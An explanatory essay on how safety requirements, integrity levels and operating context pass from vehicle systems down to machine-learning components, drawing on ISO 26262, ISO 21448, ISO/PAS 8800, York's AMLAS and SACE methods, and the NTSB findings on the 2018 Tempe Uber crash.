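# Passing safety requirements and context down to machine-learning components

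## How safety requirements pass from a system to its parts

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a larger system that performs its function using a model trained on data. It includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In a car, such a component may find lane markings or stop signs in camera images. Engineers judge safety for the whole car, because a list of detected signs can injure someone only through the car's braking or steering. The component's developers therefore need to know what it must do to keep the system safe, and under which conditions. The component's safety context consists of the hazards, operating conditions, assumptions, design facts and requirements that it receives from the larger system.

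Engineers passed safety requirements and context down to sensors, valves and ordinary software long before they used ML, and the vocabulary comes from that work. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in unfavourable surroundings. For example, a car that slows too little is in a hazardous state, and whether it hits anything depends on what is ahead. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A safety requirement states what the system or a part must do, or must never do, to keep a risk acceptable. Allocation assigns a system safety requirement, or a share of it, to a particular part. Traceability is the recorded link between a part's requirement, the hazard behind it and the test that checks it.

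The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the designers intend the system to operate. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, prefer the broader term "operational domain model", which also fits ships and robots. They argue for tying every safety claim to its conditions, using the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a factory or a retirement home. The robot may be physically the same in both places, but the hazards and remedies differ.

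"Inheritance of safety context" is a descriptive phrase for this process, and the standards mostly use other terms. Under ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers derive requirements and allocate them to elements of the architecture. McDermid and colleagues write of system requirements that "flow down" to ML elements. The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* uses the term "allocated safety requirements". Refinement is the usual name for rewriting requirements as they pass down. For example, a sensor maker cannot use "provide enough braking" until someone has turned it into specific pressures and times.

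### How an integrity level is set and inherited

A safety requirement has a grade that sets how much work its owner must do to meet it. In ISO 26262, the grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most rigorous. Parts with no ASIL requirement are classed as QM ("quality management"), which ranks below A, and ordinary good practice is enough for them.

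Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, show the grading at work. They applied the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 to a typical car brake system for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. For each hazard they went through driving situations and gave each situation three marks:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries that people may not survive).
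- Exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), for how likely the car is to be in that situation at all.
- Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), for whether the driver or others nearby can still avert the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three marks into a level. When every mark is 1 or above, the level depends on their sum: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Losing control of the car's forward motion while braking hard at medium speed in heavy traffic scores S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. An uncommanded turn while swerving and braking hard at high speed also scores S3 and C3, but such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2), so the result is B. The injuries are equally grave in both cases, so a deadly hazard can have a low ASIL if the situation is rare or the driver can usually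 cope.

The worst situation sets the ASIL for the whole hazard, but rating each situation still takes judgement. For unintended propulsion, Becker and colleagues report that one analyst rated a high-speed situation C2, another rated it C3, and they never reached consensus. By the arithmetic above, that difference changes the ASIL by one step.

For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle that takes the hazard's ASIL. The requirements they derive from the goal take the same ASIL, as do the parts that must meet them. If a part serves several goals, it takes the highest of their ASILs by default, but designers may lower it if they can show that independent parts share the job. The brake study has eight safety goals and 198 requirements derived from them, and most of those requirements each serve goals with different ASILs.

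### A brake-pressure sensor, from hazard to test

The sensor measures hydraulic pressure in the master cylinder, which turns force on the brake pedal into pressure in the brake lines. An electronic control module uses this measurement, the wheel speeds and the car's rotation to run the antilock brakes (ABS) and electronic stability control (ESC). ESC corrects a skid by braking individual wheels. A wrong pressure reading can keep ESC from activating when it is needed.

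One hazard is unintended yaw, meaning rotation of the car that the driver did not steer. The safety goal, rated ASIL B, is to prevent such rotation under all operating conditions. Becker and colleagues derive eight requirements for the master-cylinder pressure sensor, and the basic one is that it must measure the pressure and provide a valid and correct value. This requirement also serves the goals on insufficient braking and unwanted deceleration, which are both ASIL D, so the sensor is rated D even though the yaw hazard is rated only B. Diagnostics against electromagnetic interference and contamination have lower levels (B, A or QM) because Becker and colleagues rate the checks on an ASIL D part at B.

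A tolerable failure rate comes next. The brake study stops at the concept phase, before any design exists, and marks many of its thresholds "TBD". ISO 26262 supplies the ceiling in its part on hardware: random hardware failures should violate an ASIL D goal less often than 10⁻⁸ times per hour of operation, or ten times in a billion hours. That budget covers all the hardware behind the goal, from wiring to valves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the manufacturer grants the sensor 5 percent of it, which is 0.5 failures per billion hours. A sensor that fails dangerously λ times per hour, with diagnostics that catch a fraction *c* of those failures in time, leaves a residual rate of

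λ × (1 − *c*).

If a sensor has 50 dangerous failures per billion hours and its diagnostics catch 99 percent of them, 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 failures per billion hours go undetected, which is just within the sensor's share of the system's allowed failure rate.

An exact specification can then go to a supplier. With invented but plausible figures, it might require the sensor to read from 0 to 200 bar with an error of at most 2 bar, send a fresh value every 10 milliseconds, and report an internal fault within 50 milliseconds. The supplier also gets a list of the ways the part can go wrong, which is short enough to check item by item. Becker and colleagues call for diagnostics for faults in the integrated circuit, open or shorted connections, and readings that are stuck at one value, out of range or off by a constant amount.

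Engineers test the sensor on a bench and in the vehicle. On the bench, they apply known pressures and compare the output with a reference gauge, then cut a wire and time the fault report. No bench test can show a rate of half a failure per billion hours, so manufacturers calculate it from failure data on the sensor's electronic parts. For the vehicle, the brake study proposes fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault while the car is moving. The driver steers sharply one way and then the other at 100 to 130 km/h, in heavy traffic on a good road with moderate bends, while engineers short the sensor's connection or disturb it with electromagnetic interference. The system should detect the fault, deal with the yaw error, enter a state with ESC disabled and alert the driver.

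Each injected fault is labelled with the number of its cause in the earlier analysis, so each test can be traced back to a hazard. The trace also shows that the test covers only part of the sensor requirement, which is that both ESC and ABS switch off after such a fault. The expected result includes only ESC, so a team working from the test sheet alone would not check whether ABS switches off.

These tests are for verification, which the National Academies define as showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one for safety. A sensor can pass every test and still fail validation if a required value was poorly chosen.

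### What travels with the requirement

The requirement "the value must be correct" would be of little use to a supplier without context such as timing. The fault-tolerant time interval is how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs, and the system must both detect the fault and reach a safe state within it. Becker and colleagues put this interval typically at 150 to 250 milliseconds for the brake sensors. If the interval is 200 milliseconds and the system needs 150 to switch its functions off, the sensor has 50 milliseconds to detect and report the fault. A change in the control module's software can therefore tighten the timing requirement on a sensor even when the sensor itself has not changed.

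Whether a reaction is safe also depends on the car's design. "Switch off ESC and ABS and warn the driver" can count as a safe state here because the pedal still acts on the brakes through the hydraulic lines when the electronics are off. In a car without that hydraulic path, the same reaction might cause an accident.

The brake study also assumes that the tyres can transmit force to the road, that other vehicle systems send correct braking requests, and that the driver is fit to drive. Beside each assumption, it notes what further analysis is needed if the assumption does not hold, a practice worth copying. Some assumptions affect the ASIL. Unintended yaw is rated only B as a brake hazard because the analysts assume the driver can still correct it by steering. Becker and colleagues point out that the same hazard may get a higher level in an analysis of the steering system, because working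 steering can no longer be assumed.

Operating conditions are the easiest to lose when requirements pass from a system to its parts. A list of driving situations is part of the context, and it suits the component it was written for. The study describes its 201 situations by speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians, but leaves out visibility. That is reasonable for brakes, because the situations assume that braking has already begun, and fog doesn't affect whether the pressure reading is right. For a camera used to decide when to begin braking, the same list would omit perhaps the most important condition.

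### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The underlying faults include shorted wires and programming errors. Hardware fails at random, so it can be given a failure rate, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. For software, ISO 26262 therefore prescribes development and test methods that become stricter as the ASIL rises, rather than setting an hourly failure rate.

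A system can also cause harm when all its parts are working correctly. A camera with sound electronics and correctly executed code may still miss a stop sign in low sun because the conditions exceed its performance limits. Or a system may do exactly what its designers specified, but they never considered signs that a temporary worksite puts up on the left. Both are functional insufficiencies, which are limits of performance or specification that can lead to harm even when nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers them under the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). McDermid and colleagues describe the concern of SOTIF as showing that nominal behaviour is safe.

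ISO 21448 does not assign ASILs. Instead, developers search for the conditions that trigger a functional insufficiency, reduce the risk by improving the function or restricting its use, and then argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set. An ML component needs both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because the processor that runs the model can fail like any other hardware, while most of the model's errors occur without a fault.

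### Safety cases and the reach of context

A safety case combines the requirements, assumptions and test results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many engineers draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

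A GSN diagram looks like a tree with its root at the top. Rectangles contain claims, which the notation calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, for example "argue over every identified hazard". At the bottom, circles called solutions point to evidence such as a test report. Other symbols, attached to the side of a claim or strategy, show context that limits the claim's scope, assumptions that the author deliberately leaves unproven, and justifications for choices.

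Context attached to a claim also applies to the whole argument beneath that claim, so authors need not repeat it there. The supporting argument must not contradict it. SCSC apply the same rule to assumptions. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

Suppose the top claim about a braking system carries the context "air temperatures from −30 to 50 °C". A claim several levels down that the pressure sensor reads correctly must also hold across that range, even though no temperature appears near it in the diagram. A report of bench tests at 20 °C does not support that claim, however good the tests were. This rule saves repetition, but an engineer who sees only the lower part of the diagram, as a supplier often does, can miss a condition that applies to their work. The notation does not catch the error. GSN records an argument that someone asserts, and SCSC states explicitly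 that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

### How developers train and measure a model

The programmer of a conventional part writes the steps from input to output. To build an ML model, developers collect examples and let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the right answers. For a model that detects objects, people first prepare those answers by drawing a box around each object in each image and giving it a label, such as "stop sign". The developers keep some of the labelled images out of training as a test set, and use the model's results on them to estimate how it will perform on new images. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble conditions on the road.

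Two measures count the errors. Recall is the share of real objects that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real:

recall = correct detections / all real objects

precision = correct detections / all detections

If the test images contain 200 stop signs and the model reports 190, of which 180 are real, its recall is 180/200, or 90 percent, and its precision is 180/190, or about 95 percent. It has missed 20 signs and reported 10 that weren't there. In a car that brakes based on the model's output, a missed sign can cause too little deceleration, and a false detection can cause unnecessary braking. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these two hazards.

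A detection counts as correct if the model's box fits the one a person drew closely enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this fit by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For example, if two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 square pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is about 0.67. This detection is correct if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as both a missed sign and a false detection. A recall or precision figure for an object detector therefore means little without the IoU threshold.

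## Why a learned component complicates the hand-down

The brake-pressure sensor was easy to specify and test because pressure is a physical quantity. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" gives an exact distance, but nobody can write down a complete set of conditions for deciding whether a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the software part of ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers can specify a part completely and check each refinement against the one above it. The paper uses "pedestrian" as an example of a human category that breaks this assumption, because rules capture such categories only partially and people also need examples to convey them. Developers therefore rely on labelled images. The National Academies describe the specification for each learned component as a set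 of training examples.

Examples are a poor substitute for a written specification because they cover only the images in the training set, while a specification covers every possible input. For any other image, the model relies on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Examples can also fit a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Correct labels would not have prevented this if most of the bears stood in snow.

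Training a model also does not verify it. Salay and Czarnecki point out that training makes a model agree with its training set as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, so this agreement is little evidence of how the model will behave on other inputs.

They also estimated how much of the usual toolbox survives. For each ASIL, they listed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for verifying and testing software and calculated the share that still works:

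share = Σ C(*m*) × R(*m*) / Σ R(*m*)

Here R(*m*) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C(*m*) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. Without a specification, about half the methods remain usable, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable but only 26 percent of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs. Salay and Czarnecki scored the two problems separately, but a neural network that detects pedestrians has both. The percentages are weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, which may differ from how many errors it finds.

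### Partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki first advise avoiding ML where a complete specification is possible. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is such a case, because lidar (ranging by laser light), radar and conventional signal processing can do the job. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this stricter requirement could replace pedestrian detection in a car that only has to avoid pedestrians, but not in one that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. The stricter requirement also has a practical drawback, since a car that brakes for every drifting plastic bag creates a hazard for the traffic behind it.

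Where ML is unavoidable, they would replace the complete specification with two documents. One sets requirements for the data. The other is a partial specification, a formal constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, and developers should make it as strong as they can. For "pedestrian", it might include these constraints:

- A necessary condition: a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so anything taller is almost certainly something else.
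- A sufficient condition: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is almost certainly a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair fails this test and is still a pedestrian.
- An invariant, which is a change to the input that must leave the output as it was. If *F* is the classifier and *g* moves the image content one pixel to the right, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. Changes of season, lighting or snow cover can be invariants too.
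- A constraint from context: a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Developers can use such constraints to find gaps in the data, steer the training, test the finished model and check its outputs on the road. Invariants are probably the most useful for testing. An engineer can shift or darken an image and see whether the model still detects the pedestrian, without having to define "pedestrian". But someone has to decide how far the darkening may go, because at some point the person is no longer visible and the right answer changes.

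The other conditions help less than they seem to. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) propose a height limit of nine feet to filter out false detections, but this can't help when the model misses a person, because there is no output to filter. The sufficient condition could in principle catch missed pedestrians, but it faces what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", so a check for legs needs a leg detector, which developers would have to train from examples. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to an image, though they acknowledge that the best-known model of this type still gets part of its content from training. People can at least read such a model, which makes it a better basis for a safety argument than a set of images alone.

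### No parts inside to receive a requirement

A sensor maker can divide its requirement further among the pressure element, the circuit and the connector, and software architects do the same with modules. A requirement on a trained network cannot be divided this way, because the network's parameters produce each output jointly and no engineer has assigned one group of them to finding heads and another to judging distance.

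Salay and colleagues consider the extreme case, an "end-to-end" network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. With no separate lane detector or path planner, the system has no smaller parts that a team could develop and test independently, and so no unit level in ISO 26262's terms. Researchers might still find groups of neurons that seem to have distinct functions, but that structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data. Even the same data can yield a different network, since training may reach any of several solutions. A requirement attached to a group of neurons might therefore no longer correspond to any part of the network after the next update.

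For this reason, Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs. If the lane detector is a separate component, engineers can compare its output with the road and write requirements for it. This makes the undivided block smaller, but the lane detector itself has no parts. So below that level, engineers can direct requirements only at what shapes or surrounds the model, such as the training data, the training objective and the software that processes the outputs.

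The list of ways to fail is also less helpful for an ML component than it was for the brake sensor, where Becker and colleagues could match known faults with diagnostics. Salay and colleagues argue that faults in an ML component lead to only one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take that form, so they see no need for a new kind of failure analysis. Their classification is correct, but it lacks the detail that made the sensor's list useful to the engineer, because it does not identify the inputs or suggest a diagnostic.

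### Average accuracy and risk

Training normally minimises the average error over all the examples. In an invented example, two detectors face the same 1,000 pedestrians. Detector A misses 20 people, all standing on pavements well away from the car's path. Detector B misses 10, all crossing in front of the car at night. B has the higher recall, 99 percent against 98, but is far more dangerous. Recall gives every missed person the same weight, although missing someone on the pavement is harmless and missing someone in front of the car can be fatal.

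Averages also tend to hide rare cases. According to the National Academies, statistical learning typically improves performance on common inputs by sacrificing it on rare ones, and in driving, many of the dangerous inputs are rare. The Academies suggest dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and requiring much lower error rates where the possible harm is more serious. Developers can then weight the training to penalize errors in those scenarios more heavily.

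*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, a workshop paper by Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), separates accuracy from safety. It defines an output as accurate if it is close enough to the true or optimal value, and as hazardous if it crosses a threshold that engineers derive from the safety limits of the whole system. The two limits can differ, so an inaccurate output can be safe and an accurate one hazardous. The paper sorts hazardous outputs into four modes, according to whether the output was accurate and whether the developers had reason to expect it from their work before deployment.

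Their example of an expected and accurate output is a lane-keeping model trained without images of temporary or removed lane markings. On a road where old lines are still visible, the model may correctly measure the distance to the wrong line, and the car may drift into the next lane. An expected output with error occurs when small errors in the sensors and their processing add up and make the lane boundary appear farther away than it is, so the steering correction takes the car across it.

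The paper's example of an unexpected but accurate output comes from aviation. A collision-avoidance model may have learned that banking left is a good manoeuvre, which is true in many encounters. But if another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and a left turn by either can lead to a collision. The last mode, unexpected with error, includes a detector that performs well in tests but then misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

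The old lane markings matter most for passing requirements down. No accuracy target would have exposed the problem, because the distance was accurate. The missing context was that roadworks leave misleading lines behind, and somebody who knew this had to tell the people who collected the images.

Smith and colleagues suggest different remedies for different modes. For expected outputs, developers can include the conditions known to lead to a hazard in the training and test data, and penalise hazardous outputs during training. Unexpected outputs need more protection outside the model, such as monitors that detect an unsafe output and a fallback that takes over. The modes are categories for analysts to use. The paper illustrates them with hypothetical cases and has no data on how often each occurs.

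### Errors that last from one image to the next

A car's camera delivers many images per second, but successive images of the same scene are nearly identical, so a model that misses a person in one image will probably miss her in the next. If it misses a woman because her coat blends into the background, for example, the coat and the background will still be there a moment later. A single missed detection would hardly matter if errors were random, because the next image would offer another chance. The dependence between errors therefore has a large effect on calculated failure rates.

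A learned component also changes the form of the requirement. In *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023), a set of slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, the sample requirement for pedestrian detection applies to any sequence of inputs, not to each image alone. This is closer to what the braking function needs, because it can tolerate an isolated missed detection but not a long run of them.

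### The Tempe crash

Smith and colleagues note that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on its interactions with other components, but they leave those interactions out of their analysis. An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how important such interactions can be.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's records. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

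The classification mattered because another part of the software used it to predict where each object would go. This predictor combined a typical goal for the object's class with the object's tracking history, meaning its previous positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. When an object's class changed, the predictor discarded its tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", meaning unknown, and treated them as stationary.

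| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
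| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each new label discarded the history showing that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for history to build up, the predictor gave her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, which was to travel along the lane, so neither predicted path crossed the car's. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

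Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the emergency logic then suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system also limited its braking to 7 m/s², and it did not brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid within its limits. After the one-second delay, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

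Detection came early enough for the car to stop. According to the NTSB, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go. At that speed, and within Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, stopping would have taken roughly 42 metres. But the predictor's output did not indicate that the car needed to brake.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The sensors found an object, the predictor applied its rules, and the emergency logic stayed within its limits. The labels were wrong, and the predictor's rules turned those errors into wrong paths. A different predictor could have detected from the object's positions alone that it was crossing the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow maximum braking to reduce the severity of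 a collision.

Salay and Czarnecki observe that an object detector may produce both a box and a class, and that the class needs less rigour if only the box affects safety. In Tempe, the class also affected safety because the predictor used it. A team developing the classifier could not have learned this from the classifier alone. It would have needed to know how the predictor used the class, and that frequent changes of class might do more harm than one consistent error.

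The operating conditions did not match the design either. Uber allowed tests at any hour on urban roads, where people cross away from crosswalks, yet the NTSB found that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had not corrected the omission even though its test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so the crash does not prove that ML caused a death. It also found Uber's risk assessment and oversight of operators inadequate. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The interface between labels and predictions would have been just as dangerous if conventional code had produced the labels, although a learned classifier makes unstable labels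 more likely when an object looks unlike its training examples.

### Changing the process or adding to it

Engineers often draw the development process as a V. Requirements pass down the left branch from the system to its parts, and tests come back up the right. The National Academies conclude that this model needs to change for ML components. They accept that such components have significant error rates, partly because sensors cannot detect everything and the methods are statistical. The rest of the system must allow for these errors. For example, if the vision software cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and try again from closer range.

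They would also change what developers write down. The specification for an ML component should state how much training data it needs and how that data must vary, for example in the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. The component should report calibrated uncertainty, so that statements to which it assigns 99 percent probability are right 99 percent of the time. Testers should look for accidental cues, such as the snow behind the bears.

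A car restricted to good weather needs some way to recognise bad weather, and if a trained model does that job, it will make errors too, as will a trained detector that warns of unfamiliar objects. Tests of these safeguards assume that the developers' examples are representative of unfamiliar conditions, and the National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use. They judge that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards because the underlying statistical assumptions discount rare events. They propose redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions.

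McDermid and colleagues argue, more conservatively, that autonomy does not overturn established safety principles, such as the search for single points of failure, but that existing methods need supplements. Their supplements include two analyses that come between the safety work on the whole system and the work on its ML components. The first identifies errors in the system's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a hazardous decision. The second identifies decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. Each produces safety requirements for the components concerned.

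The Tempe crash gives their view some support. Uber's system discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. An ordinary interface review could have found this flaw by asking what happens when the label is wrong or unstable. The NTSB found that Uber's automated-driving group lacked both risk-assessment mechanisms and staff with a background in safety management. Because established methods were largely missing, the crash cannot show that they would have failed.

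The two positions differ less than their wording suggests. The National Academies keep hazard analysis, requirements, and verification by a separate team, and McDermid and colleagues accept that ML components need their own methods for data, training and testing. Engineers can use the old process to show that a pedestrian detector needs a requirement and to trace that requirement to a hazard, but it gives them no established way to judge when a set of images defines "pedestrian" well enough. McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach, like the standards, is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs, so two competent teams could follow it faithfully and demand very different levels of evidence for the same detector.

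## Deciding what the ML component must know and how much to ask of it

The people who train a pedestrian detector need the engineers responsible for the whole car to describe the roads and the vehicle in which the detector will work. They also need those engineers to decide how much of the car's safety will depend on it, because a detector that works alone has to meet stricter demands than one whose mistakes a radar can catch.

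### From operating context to allocated requirement

The University of York has published a method for each side of the handover of safety requirements from the system to the ML component. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system, and Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers the ML component.

SACE has eight stages, and the first four lead to requirements for individual components. In stage 1, engineers define the operating context. For a driverless car, for example, this covers the roads, speeds, weather and road users it will meet and the tasks it will perform by itself. In stage 2, they look for hazardous scenarios, which combine a situation with something the car might do in it, such as driving on towards an occupied pedestrian crossing. In stage 3, they write a safe operating concept, which describes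 how the car must behave to keep the risk of those scenarios acceptable. It might require the car to slow down whenever a parked van hides part of the crossing. In stage 4, they turn that behaviour into safety requirements for components such as the detector, the planner and the brakes.

The component comes last because the consequences of its errors depend on context. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car on a motorway that recognises a sign correctly but gets its location wrong. If the sign applies only to cars leaving the motorway, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway. On another road, the same error might have no effect.

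*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts with the system safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and its architecture, and the ML component. Engineers use these four inputs to determine which safety requirements to allocate to the component. An allocated requirement does not yet mention ML or any performance measure, because it should hold whatever technology the developers choose. In the guidance's example, a car's object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing.

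A short calculation shows how a figure like 50 metres depends on the other documents. A car at speed *v* that takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². It can stop within 50 metres from any speed up to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 m/s², that maximum speed falls to about 65 km/h. At 90 km/h on a dry road it needs 75 metres, so a detector that meets its 50-metre requirement would still report the pedestrian too late. Someone who receives only that requirement cannot tell when it stops being enough, because that depends on the speed limit and the rain, which belong in the description of the environment, and on the reaction time and the brakes, which belong in the description of the system.

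Examples from medicine are less obvious. Hawkins and colleagues mention that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. When beds are short, admitted patients are likely to be sicker, so the model is applied to a different population even though neither the model nor the disease has changed. For a cancer-screening model, the description should state which types and configurations of X-ray machine may supply the images and how closely an independent clinician checks the result.

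That clinician also affects how much the engineers ask of the model. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter requirement where a conventional component provides redundancy, and they tell engineers to account for people who oversee the ML component or take over when it fails. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result too readily. Like the distracted operator in Tempe, a clinician who nearly always agrees with the model adds little protection.

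The system requirements should also state the acceptable level of risk. Otherwise, the component's developers have no basis for deciding how often it may fail. Engineers can take this level from the performance of an existing system, from a standard, or from experts and users who know the setting.

### The assumption at the top of the component's argument

Hawkins and colleagues provide the start of the component's safety case as a GSN pattern, a diagram with blanks for each project's details. Its top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment. They attach the allocated requirements and the descriptions of the environment, system and component to this claim as context. The argument then splits into one branch on the component's development, starting with the ML safety requirements, and another on its deployment in the system.

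The top claim also depends on the assumption that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly because the system safety process is responsible for justifying it, and they want the supporting argument and evidence in the safety case for the whole system.

This division is reasonable, since ML developers can hardly redo the hazard analysis of a car. But it can go wrong if each side relies on the other. The detector's developers assume that 50 metres is right and show that they meet it. The car's engineers receive a well-supported safety case for the detector and treat it as evidence that the detector is safe in their car, which they now want to sell for roads with a limit of 90 km/h. At that speed 50 metres may be too short, so the car may hit someone even though neither document contains a false statement about the detector.

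Somebody needs to check the assumption. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) break this check down usefully in the argument templates they wrote at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the defence laboratory Dstl. To replace the claim "this system has the property we want" with "this system meets these requirements", they ask for a supporting argument that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The crossing example is only an illustration, but as written it would fail all three criteria. "Close to" has no stated distance. The requirement covers missed pedestrians but omits false detections, which cause needless braking. It is valid only up to a certain speed.

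Bloomfield and colleagues also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. One kind, such as a car that reaches the crossing at 90 km/h, gives grounds for believing the opposite of the claim. The other kind, such as a hazard analysis by people who have never driven in the city, only casts doubt on the support for the claim. Writing such doubts next to the assumption, instead of just marking it "assumed correct", gives the system team a list of things to answer.

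### The division of labour in ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry's own guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), draws the boundary in nearly the same place. Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside its scope because they belong to the engineering of the whole vehicle. The document covers AI in safety-related electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles other than mopeds. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full International Standard.

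The vocabulary of ISO/PAS 8800 differs slightly from York's. An "AI system" in ISO/PAS 8800 contains one or more AI components, which may be trained models or the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained models, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, its conventional parts and any conventional software inside the AI system. A program that resizes camera images for a neural network therefore needs the ordinary ISO 26262 software process, even though it is used only with the network.

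Safety requirements pass from the vehicle function to the AI system, but information must also pass back. Skoglund and colleagues give three reasons why an AI system may be unable to meet its requirements. The developers may not find suitable data for training and testing, the model may not generalise to new conditions, or there may be too little evidence that it complies, even if it is good enough. In each case, the AI team must report the shortfall to the engineers of the encompassing system, who can restrict the operating conditions, add other sensors or otherwise change the design.

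The same applies when the AI team narrows the range of inputs its claims cover. Suppose the developers of a stop-sign detector find too few images with the sun just above the horizon and exclude this condition from their specification. Their test results improve and the specification is accurate, but the car still drives west in the evening. Unless the vehicle team learns of the exclusion, the car will operate in a condition for which no component has a requirement. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that this risk is not unique to ML, because any system that operates in an open environment needs a careful definition of its inputs. ML adds another way to exclude a condition by accident, since a lack of images can have the same effect as a deliberate exclusion.

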